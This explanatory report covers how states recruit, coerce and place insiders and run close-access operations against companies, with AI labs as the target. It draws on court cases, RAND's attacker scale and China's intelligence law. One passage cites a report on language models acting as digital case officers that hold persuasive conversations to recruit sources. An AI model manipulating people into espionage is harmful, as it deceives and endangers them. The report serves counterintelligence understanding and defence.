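# Human intelligence and close-access operations by states, and what they could achieve against AI labs

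## What human intelligence and close access are, and who can use them

A state can try to steal a company's secrets remotely or in person. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* (2018), US prosecutors allege that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, set up a web domain imitating that of Westinghouse, the American nuclear company, and emailed its employees to collect their passwords. This didn't require anyone to go near the company's offices, whereas someone has to carry a hidden recorder into the room. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer did so in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

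Human intelligence is information that a state obtains through people it recruits, pressures, places or deceives. Close access is collection or tampering that requires someone or something to be physically at or near the target. The two are often combined, as when an employee working for a foreign service plants a device. Either can also happen alone. An employee can pass on what a colleague said at lunch without touching any equipment, and a team can attack a hotel's Wi-Fi from a parked car without knowing anyone inside.

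Official definitions differ slightly from the ones used here. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a page from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists human intelligence as one of six ways of collecting intelligence, along with others such as intercepting signals and imagery. According to the page, most human intelligence comes from people who collect openly, such as military attachés, but only secret collection matters for theft from companies. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* (2009) describes close access as someone near a computer installing hardware or software on it, at any point from the factory to the desk. This report uses the term more broadly, to include microphones, and antennas that pick up a machine's stray signals without altering it.

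The National Academies' *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) rates remote attacks as generally much cheaper, safer and easier than attacks that need physical proximity or a compromised employee. The National Academies volume of 2009 adds that an attacker who goes in person may get caught, and that reaching more machines requires sending more people. Tampering early in a supply chain is an exception, because one change can end up in many machines. In return for these drawbacks, the attacker gets a way past the defences at the edge of the network. It can even be a way across an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside.

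The GRU officers seem to have made the same calculation. In their indictment, hosted by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, prosecutors say "on-site" or "close access" operations followed when remote hacking failed or gave too little access. If that pattern is general, a company that improves its network security also gives a determined state more reason to send people.

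### Sources, case officers and insiders

A source is a person with access to the target who passes information to a foreign service. The CIA calls this person an agent or an asset, but "source" is clearer when discussing AI, because "agent" also means software that acts by itself. A case officer is the intelligence officer who recruits and directs the source. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* divides the job into "spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, and handling". Tasking is the set of instructions a service gives a source about what to obtain or do. At an AI company, the tasking might be as narrow as finding out when the next large training run starts.

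An insider is anyone an organisation has given access to its premises, systems or information, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Most insiders are not sources for an intelligence service. A source recruited in place is an insider who already worked at the target when the service approached them. A placed agent was working for the service first and took the job on its behalf.

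Ordinary social engineering, meaning the use of deception to get someone to open a door or give up a password, overlaps with these operations but is distinct from them. A phishing attack uses the employee to reach a computer, and the contact may last one click. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, groups social engineering with stolen credentials and lists bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates separately under human intelligence. Elicitation, in which someone draws information out of a person through what looks like normal conversation, is harder to classify. An engineer who explains a training method to a friendly "consultant" has been deceived, as in phishing, but has handed over the secret itself. If the consultant works for a foreign intelligence service, this is human intelligence, and the engineer is an unwitting source.

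From inside the company, theft by a competitor can look identical to theft by a state, since in both cases an employee may copy files and leave. The two differ in who directed the theft and who was meant to benefit. US law makes roughly this distinction. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or person acting for it, while theft of trade secrets does not. Proving this link is often the difficult part, especially when the rival firm has ties to a state. A conviction for trade-secret theft is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence operation unless something else in the record points to an intelligence service.

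### What an AI developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Producing them costs far more than using them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a trained model. A thief would still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, called these needs fairly minor in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo also pointed out that the developer's safeguards stop working once the weights are stolen, because the thief can train away the model's refusals and nobody is monitoring its use.

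In 2024, RAND put the size of a frontier model's weights at terabytes and expected it to grow. One terabyte is equivalent to about a million long novels in plain text, so a person couldn't memorise the weights or read them out over the phone. Sending a single terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. But a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, which is one reason physical access to the machines matters.

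Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes methods used before and during training, methods for improving a model afterwards, and ways of running it more efficiently. It illustrates the value of these insights with language models, where better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

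Some of these insights are long, such as a complete custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others come down to a few sentences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey them. Even a very valuable insight can be short. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is a compact idea, and participants in the RAND workshop thought that an insight of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call. Many people also need such knowledge to do their jobs, whereas few need to copy the whole weights file. The main defence is compartmentation, dividing information so that each person knows only the part their work needs.

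A stolen insight is worth less to a state that lacks the means to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A state that had learned the technique before publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on, provided it had the computing power, data and engineers to train any. The technique alone would not have given it a model to run, as stolen weights would. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

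### RAND's five operational capacities

States vary enormously in what they can do against such a target. RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the scale unchanged. Each definition describes an operation "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a given team, so the figures below are upper limits.

| Operational capacity | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
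|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
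| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people from a variety of professions, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, and state resources |

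RAND's OC5 category covers operations comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion each. These people have knowledge and skills years ahead of anything public, and they come from several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations. They can draw on infrastructure and access that the state has developed over decades, and on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. RAND reserves the category for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. By contrast, it estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

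Human intelligence and physical operations are part of the definition from OC4 upwards, so OC5 means more than a very good hacking team. Weaker attackers can also exploit people, as the experts RAND consulted for the 2026 report believed. But these attackers lack an intelligence service with case officers, diplomatic passports and time.

RAND rates operations rather than individuals, so an insider's rating depends on who else is involved. A disgruntled researcher who steals files alone counts as OC3, but the same researcher supported by a case officer and a technical team would be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. A company's plans for insiders who act alone may not cover an operation of that kind.

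RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification. It combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and prior access into one number, and its categories mark points along a continuum. The figures come from consultation with experts, who agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the three lower categories. Budgets can also mislead, because a state that already maintains a capability pays little extra to use it again. The scale measures what an attacker could bring to an operation, not whether any state has chosen to spend that much on an operation against an AI company.

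### The evidence and its biases

Court records give the most checkable detail about these operations, but they over-represent the ones that failed. A case reaches court only if someone notices the operation, identifies a suspect and decides to bring charges, which a government may decline to do if a trial would expose its own secrets. In the GRU case, part of the evidence for successful operations came from a failed one. Dutch military intelligence interrupted a team in The Hague in April 2018, and the team abandoned its equipment. The Justice Department reported that data on the equipment confirmed its earlier use at hotels in Switzerland and Malaysia.

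Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but it is consistent with what one would expect. Lawfare's *Takeaways From the Latest Russian Hacking Indictment* concluded that Russian intelligence makes mistakes and that the origins of such attacks eventually come out. The mistakes are clear, but the second conclusion does not follow, because an operation nobody traced produces no indictment.

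Declassified histories can describe successes, including the agency's own, but the agency chooses what to release, usually decades later, when the technology is obsolete and the embarrassment has faded. Leaked documents are more recent and were never meant for the public. They show what an agency planned or told its managers, but often not what it obtained. Whoever leaked them also chose which documents to release.

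Press accounts with unnamed sources may be the only record of a recent case. Readers cannot judge what those sources knew or wanted, and two articles may rely on the same source. Victims' own statements have a different bias. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo observed that companies often play down what they lost, while governments tend to keep it classified.

Experiments show that a technique works under conditions the researchers chose, but not that a state has used it. Nevo described a USB cable, on sale for $180, that can give an attacker remote control of a computer, but did not know whether anyone had used one in a real attack. Statistics cover real cases, but only those that somebody detected and counted. Prosecutions can rise because there is more spying or because more investigators are looking for it.

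How much a court record establishes depends largely on how far the case has got. In the US federal system, a complaint is a sworn statement, usually by an investigator, that sets out probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. A judge reviews it, often before the defence has said anything. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecutors' evidence in private and applies the same standard. The Justice Department describes the charges in the GRU indictment as "merely accusations". They may remain accusations, since some of the officers are in Russia and, as TechTarget reported, some experts doubted they would ever stand trial.

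A conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it establishes guilt only of that offence. Someone who pleads guilty to lying to investigators or exporting goods without a licence has not admitted to spying, even if the original complaint alleged it.

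## How a state recruits an employee

A case officer's work, from spotting to handling, follows a sequence that intelligence officers call the recruitment cycle. It seems to vary little between countries. James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, told a US jury that every service recruits spies in the same way, according to Judge Davis's 2024 appeals court ruling in *United States v. Xu*. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, divides the cycle into six steps.

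Spotting means finding people who could supply something that analysts or policymakers already want. Assessing means checking whether the person really has access to it, since a vice president may know less about a training run than a junior engineer. The case officer also starts to work out what motivates the person and whether they would suit secret work. In the developing stage, the officer builds a relationship and finds out how the person responds to small requests. Recruiting is when the person agrees to work for the service. Handling then covers meetings, training, tasking, and debriefing, in which the source reports what they have learned. Finally, the officer passes the source to a colleague or breaks off contact.

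The first three stages do not require any theft, so software that flags unusual downloads has nothing to detect. While a case officer assesses an engineer, the engineer sees only a new acquaintance interested in the field.

### Why people agree

The traditional list of motives is known by the mnemonic MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Burkett illustrates money with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million before his arrest in 1994. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, is an example of ideology because she spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a Cuban salary. Ego includes resentment, such as that of an officer who missed a promotion and wants to hurt the institution responsible.

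Compromise means blackmail or other pressure. According to Burkett, CIA training discourages it, because a source who cooperates out of fear tends to be angry, does only enough to avoid punishment and may turn on the case officer. Other services are more willing to use it, and some pressure a person's relatives.

Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness, and uses Ames to show why. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, hoping to avoid bankruptcy with a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety, and that it could protect him better if it knew which of its own people might report him to the CIA. Ames then wrote a list naming almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. Debt explains why he went to the embassy, but he had already been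 paid when he wrote the list.

To explain what happened in between, Burkett turns to the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who identified six principles of persuasion. Their mnemonic is RASCLS.

| Principle | What it means | Burkett's example from recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should repay a gift or favour | The officer helps with a visa or a minor problem |
| Authority | People tend to go along with someone of high standing | The officer appears to be a successful businessperson who can hire consultants |
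| Scarcity | An opportunity seems more valuable when it may soon disappear | The officer presents the offer as a fleeting chance |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | A request for an internal phone directory comes before requests for closely held secrets |
| Liking | People trust those who resemble them and praise them | The officer moves from associate to friend to confidant |
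| Social proof | People look to others to judge what is normal | The officer mentions others who made the same choice |

The main correction to MICE, which lists weaknesses to look for, is that a case officer can also shape a person's motives. RASCLS lists ways in which a relationship can change what someone is willing to do. Burkett believes that an officer who assumes a source only wants money will use money to control them, and can make a committed source feel like a hired hand. MICE also makes the pool of candidates look smaller than it is, because someone with no debts, grudges or embarrassing secrets can still feel obliged to return a favour.

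The evidence for RASCLS is thinner for espionage than for persuasion in general. Burkett illustrates one technique with a story about Cialdini buying two chocolate bars from a Boy Scout, which carried no risk of prison, as spying does. Burkett also applies the principles to famous spies in hindsight, when it is easy to make them fit. But the two accounts are compatible, and a company that screens its staff only for debts and grievances would be preparing for only one of them and could miss, for example, a well-paid engineer who enjoys being a guest lecturer.

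### Xu Yanjun and the GE Aviation engineer

Xu Yanjun was an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. He was a deputy division director in a Jiangsu province bureau that collects scientific and technical intelligence, and his task was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Davis's ruling describes the spotting, assessing and developing stages of the cycle, but no clear moment of recruitment. The account ends with Xu's arrest, by which time the FBI was controlling the engineer's side of the contact.

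Spotting began with a technical need. Xu worked with experts from China's state-owned aviation companies and from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before a foreign guest arrived, Xu told these experts which technology he was after. They then met the guest, and afterwards judged how useful the information was and what to ask for next. Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited many foreign specialists to give talks in China, usually people with connections to the country. Their targets included staff at Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran. A related operation against Safran relied on malware carried into the company's Suzhou plant.

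In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in the company's composite fan blades, received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng. Chen claimed to head the office for international exchange at a university in Nanjing. He invited Zheng to lecture there, offered to cover his travel costs and suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as a topic. Zheng accepted because he was already planning to visit family in China.

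The messages also gave the MSS a chance to assess him. Zheng replied that an agreement with GE prevented him from discussing his work there or sharing proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he downloaded five export-controlled training documents to his personal computer without permission. The ruling does not establish that Xu knew about the download or received the documents.

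Developing began in person in China, where Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui" and was supposedly a director of the Jiangsu Provincial Association for Science and Technology. After the lecture, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for the talk and his travel, which Zheng understood to have come from "Qu". Xu then told Zheng he was welcome back at any time. On Burkett's account, the fee would have created an obligation, and the title of director would have given Xu authority.

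The FBI started investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and the government agreed not to prosecute him. From then on he acted at the FBI's direction, so the later messages are good evidence of what Xu wanted but not of what an engineer acting alone would have given him.

Xu's requests grew quickly. He sent a list of "domestic requirements", questions that Zheng could not properly discuss without touching on trade secrets. He asked for a directory of every file on Zheng's computer. After seeing it, he asked Zheng to copy files to a portable drive and to bring his work computer to Europe, where GE was supposedly sending him. He also warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email account.

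Olson testified that the laptop request showed the operation "moving into the producing stage", but in the same answer described Zheng as a "potential agent". The uncertainty is understandable, because Davis recounts no occasion on which Xu revealed his employer or asked Zheng to become a spy. Xu kept asking for a little more, as the principle of commitment and consistency would suggest. Recruiting is a distinct step in Burkett's cycle, but in practice an employee may be well past it before noticing they had a decision to make.

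In April 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague at the FBI's request. Xu had come to meet Zheng with $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. Investigators also recovered photographs of Zheng and his family, and a handwritten note with detailed questions about the fan blades. The two men had four phones. Investigators got into three, but someone remotely erased the fourth soon after the arrests.

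Xu became the first Chinese intelligence officer to face trial in the United States after extradition, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. His defence was that he had only wanted publicly available information, but Davis thought that the false name and cover story made little sense if that was all he wanted. In November 2021 the jury found Xu guilty on all four counts: two of conspiracy, covering several aviation companies, and two of attempting to steal GE's secrets. Because the GE counts were for attempt, the convictions don't establish that the theft succeeded.

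A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. The judge estimated the intended loss at about $50 million, by assuming that a Chinese rival would have taken 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024 and rejected Xu's arguments again in an amended opinion in August, as the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024) reports. According to Fox News, President Biden granted Xu clemency on 22 November 2024 in an exchange that freed three Americans held in China. Xu had been arrested about six and a half years earlier.

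AI researchers are also invited to lecture abroad, and presumably almost all of these invitations are genuine. Xu still needed files after the talk in Nanjing, but an AI researcher may be able to give away an algorithmic insight while answering a question from the audience. A service could therefore get something valuable while still in the developing stage, without asking for the researcher's laptop.

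### Job offers and sham consultancies

Xu's method took time, because each target needed a host, a trip and a talk. The early stages take far less time and effort on professional networks. People list their employer, speciality and past projects there for recruiters to find, and an intelligence service can do much of its spotting by reading the same profiles. A job offer also gives a stranger an acceptable reason to ask what someone works on.

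In early 2017 a supposed headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on LinkedIn and put him in touch with a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory visited Shanghai twice that spring and came back with a phone for secret communication. A jury convicted him in 2018 of conspiring to pass defence information to China, and he received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019.

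Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who recruited for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. He admitted setting up a fake consultancy under the name of a well-known American firm and advertising jobs there. More than 400 people sent him their CVs, and he estimated that 90% of them were US military or government personnel with security clearances. He passed the interesting CVs to a Chinese intelligence officer.

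Yeo also looked on LinkedIn for people who were unhappy at work or short of money, and paid some of them to write reports that he said were for clients in Asia. One was an army officer at the Pentagon, who received about $2,000 for a paper on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. These writers were sources even if they believed they were consultants. Yeo's approach fits both theories of motive. He looked for money troubles and grievances, as MICE would suggest, and started with harmless-looking paid work, which is a small commitment. He received a 14-month sentence.

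Several governments have since warned about the same method. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former federal employees about foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, posing online as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, alerted members of Parliament to two LinkedIn profiles of supposed headhunters, which it connected to the MSS. China denied the accusation.

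The official figures mostly show how many people foreign spies can reach. Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security service, said in July 2025 that more than 35,000 Australians had indicated on one professional network that they had access to sensitive information. About 7,000 of them mentioned their work in defence. In 2023, MI5's director general said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. MI5 hasn't published how it reached that figure or how many people responded. Each message costs a spy service almost nothing, so even a very low success rate could be worthwhile.

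AI may further reduce the work of recruiting a source. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 report from the American think tank SCSP, considers how persuasive language models and digital personas could be used in the recruitment cycle. A model could plausibly keep up hundreds of friendly conversations with people about their careers. It is less clear whether it could replace the in-person meetings where a source hands over material and collects money.

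### Intermediaries and cash in a locker

Once someone is providing information, the service has to pay them and stay in touch without exposing its own officers. The MSS used two Chinese nationals, Liren Lai and Yuance Chen, for this. Chen was a legal permanent resident living in Oregon. The FBI arrested both men in June 2025, and they later pleaded guilty to acting as agents of China's government without notifying the US attorney general, and to conspiring to do so. On 30 October 2026 a court sentenced each of them to 30 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents* (2026).

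Lai recruited Chen and at first passed messages between him and the MSS. Chen later took assignments directly from its officers. In January 2022, while both men were in China, they arranged for people in the United States to leave a backpack containing about $10,000 in a locker at a recreational facility in Livermore, California. This was a dead drop, in which one person leaves money or information for another to collect so that the two never meet. According to the Justice Department (2025), the original complaint described the cash as payment for national security information that the MSS had already received.

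This put several people between the MSS officer and whoever received the money. If the FBI had caught the person with the backpack, that person might have known only who had asked for the favour. But each additional helper can also make a mistake or talk to investigators. The MSS was apparently willing to use the arrangement again. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) reports that Lai received instructions in May 2025 to arrange another payment, of about $20,000.

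Chen also spotted and assessed possible recruits. According to the 2025 complaint, he photographed a noticeboard at a Navy recruitment centre in California that showed the names and hometowns of recent recruits, most of whom had listed "China" as their hometown. The complaint also alleges that he contacted a Navy employee over social media on MSS instructions, later arranged to tour an aircraft carrier with that employee, and reported on them to the MSS. He kept detailed biographical notes on possible targets, according to IANS's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026). Lai brought him a phone for secret communication in March 2023, and Chen met intelligence officers in China in 2024 and 2025.

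The guilty pleas establish that both men worked for the MSS, but not that anyone in the Navy agreed to spy. The case gives AI companies a reason not to assume that a recruiter will be a diplomat or a visiting official, since Chen lived in an Oregon suburb. The Justice Department's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026) suggests that an intermediary can also be a citizen of the target country. Thomas Pauken, an American who had lived and worked in China, received a two-year sentence in September 2026 for acting as a Chinese agent inside the United States.

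### The Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026 news broke that US officials suspected a Chinese intelligence asset had gained access to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. The officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and an executive at the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed, was sending information to Beijing, according to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* report. She is not related to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer, and officials were also looking into whether she had steered advanced Nvidia chips to China.

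*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials believed that the MSS had recruited Alice Huang and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China has denied any espionage. No court has tested the officials' claims, and the surveillance behind them is not public.

Business Standard's *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026) reports that Huang had described the relationship as purely business. On 8 November he told employees in a letter that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Ma writes that he acknowledged an affair with the suspected spy, but Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal*, notes that the letter did not name the woman. Neither account says he admitted passing on secrets or knowing of any link to Chinese intelligence.

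Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation the same day. It said it had no reason at that point to believe anyone had compromised company secrets or national security (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry*, 2026). The investigation had only just begun, so this was the board's initial view rather than a finding. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the inquiry would continue. By 24 November the board had unanimously reinstated him (Huamani and Chan, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, 2026).

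If the officials are right, the MSS recruited Alice Huang and she reported to it. It would not follow that anyone recruited Jensen Huang. A recruit has agreed to do something for the service, or at least carries out its requests, and nobody has publicly accused him of either. If he told her something confidential and she passed it on, he would have been an unwitting source, like the engineer who confides in a friendly consultant. If he told her nothing of value, he would have been a target. An affair would be compatible with either case, and also with a relationship that the MSS did not plan and only later tried to use.

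A personal relationship without proven tasking is therefore better described as access. In the cases of Xu, Lai and Chen, investigators had evidence of instructions, payments and meetings with intelligence officers. The public evidence about Nvidia only describes what officials believe. The distinction matters more to the person under suspicion than to a security team, which would want to know about the contact either way.

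The security team may also find it hard to intervene. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach to an executive rarely begins with a request for secrets and may instead start with a business introduction or on a dating app. By the time someone raises concerns, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". AI companies have begun to prepare their staff for such approaches. OpenAI's security briefings include the story of Russian operatives who sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and then tried other women and men, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Unlike an engineer, a chief executive has no manager to report such a visit to, only the board.

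## Coercion through family, law and fear

An intelligence service can use seduction to win someone's trust or to get photographs for blackmail. Blackmail is a form of coercion, which means getting cooperation by threatening a loss, while inducement means offering a gain. An officer who offers to find an engineer's mother a better hospital is using inducement, but hinting that she could lose her hospital bed is coercion. Inducement can turn into coercion once the family depends on the favour.

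A legal duty to cooperate applies even to people whom nobody has threatened. An official can use it to coerce someone by reminding them of the penalty for refusing. Threats can also work without any law behind them.

### Blackmail and past payments

John Vassall worked as a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow from 1954 to 1956. The KGB drew him into a sexual trap, took compromising photographs and blackmailed him into passing on secrets, according to The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5*. He kept spying after he returned to Britain, where he worked at the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. In 1962 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

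Vassall was gay, and sex between men was a crime in Britain at the time. He couldn't report the blackmail without admitting to an offence and probably losing his job. An employee of an American AI company today would have far less reason to hide being gay, but might be just as anxious to hide an affair or a drug habit. A secret is much less useful for blackmail once the person has told their employer, which is one reason security vetters ask about private life.

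The KGB also paid Vassall, and it is hard to tell how much the blackmail and the money each contributed to his spying. A National Archives talk about his motives draws on his 1975 autobiography, and he had an obvious reason to stress the blackmail over the money.

Payments alone can give a service a way to coerce a source. Once a source has accepted money for secrets, the service has evidence of a crime, and a source who wants to stop has to consider what it might do with that evidence, even if the intelligence officer never mentions it. Someone who thought the work was innocent could also be caught this way. For example, the army officer who wrote a paper for Dickson Yeo's sham consultancy might have found the fee awkward to explain. But Yeo's guilty plea didn't cover blackmail, so his case only illustrates how a payment could make someone vulnerable to it. The threat is weakened by the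 fact that a service that exposes its own source loses that source for good and reveals its operation.

### Relatives, exit bans and passports

A state that can't easily punish an engineer in San Francisco may be able to punish the engineer's parents, for example by taking away a job or business licence, or by detaining them. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national centre for research on China, Carlsson (2025) argues that family ties or property in China can give the authorities a hold over people abroad, whatever passport they carry. Changing nationality may not protect someone. Gui Minhai is a Swedish citizen, but the Chinese authorities maintain that he has taken back his Chinese citizenship.

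The state can also act directly against an engineer who visits those parents. It can impose an exit ban, which stops a person from leaving the country. Even a few months could be very damaging for someone with a job and a home abroad, and officials could offer to lift the ban in return for help. Detention also gives the authorities access to a traveller's devices. One Russian programmer got his phone back from custody with spyware on it. People who never travel can also be intimidated near home. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, the American data analysis company.

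China widened its formal powers to impose exit bans on 15 September 2026. The new rules allow the authorities to stop citizens they consider a danger to "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Breaking the rules on importing or exporting technology can also lead to a ban. A ban for illegal activities abroad can last from six months to three years from the day the person returns to China. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, pointed out that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. A Chinese researcher at a foreign lab might therefore not know before a visit home whether the rules applied to them.

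The Chinese AI staff known to face travel restrictions work for China's own companies. In 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, but did not formally ban them from going. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says officials feared that the travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that the United States might detain them to use as leverage in negotiations.

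The restrictions became stricter in 2026. By May, people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* (Tom's Hardware) reports that some AI engineers previously only had to report their trips. The authorities reportedly chose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just by employer or rank. Companies also asked top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (The Next Web).

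InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) reports that in September the controls were extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now needed permission for even a short trip abroad. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal. All of the 2026 accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another.

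These measures are apparently meant to keep China's own secrets in the country. An executive whose children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to return from a conference in California. Forcing an employee of an American lab to steal would go further, but the pressure would work the same way, because a state that can decide whether someone's family may travel can use that power to threaten them.

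### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says the law requires "all Chinese everywhere" to cooperate with the intelligence services. If so, every Chinese citizen at an American AI lab is a potential source, whatever they think of their government.

This argument starts from Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. In the translation given by Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, "any organization or citizen shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and must do so "according to law". Citizens must also keep any intelligence secrets they know. Article 14 lets the agencies "demand" this help in Tanner's translation, and "request" it in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the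 country’s future intelligence competitions*. A Canadian member of parliament who argued that the law binds Chinese nationals abroad also cited Article 10, according to openparliament.ca. That article lets the agencies operate "domestically and abroad", but it doesn't specify where a citizen's duty to help them applies.

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security law, gives several reasons to think the duty is enforceable. The authorities can detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from simply failing to help. It mentions no right to refuse. A company may be able to complain about an improper demand, perhaps only to the agency that made it, but the law contains no procedure for suspending the demand in the meantime. China's 2014 Counterespionage Law mostly required people to help stop foreign spies, while the 2017 law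 also requires them to help China collect intelligence.

The duty's scope depends partly on what counts as intelligence work, which the law doesn't define. Du and Yu (2020), writing in *China Laws Portal*, say the agencies gather intelligence about harmful acts with a foreign connection, so that China can prevent or punish them. Copying an American company's training method doesn't obviously fit that description. But Tanner points to other articles that allow intelligence work to protect almost any national interest, including the "sustainable development of the economy and society", which would easily cover an AI secret.

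Tanner and Carlsson also disagree about which organisations the law covers. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises and social groups, but the final text says only "organization". Tanner treats this as a concession, though perhaps one of little practical help to companies. Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the general word so that no organisation would be exempt.

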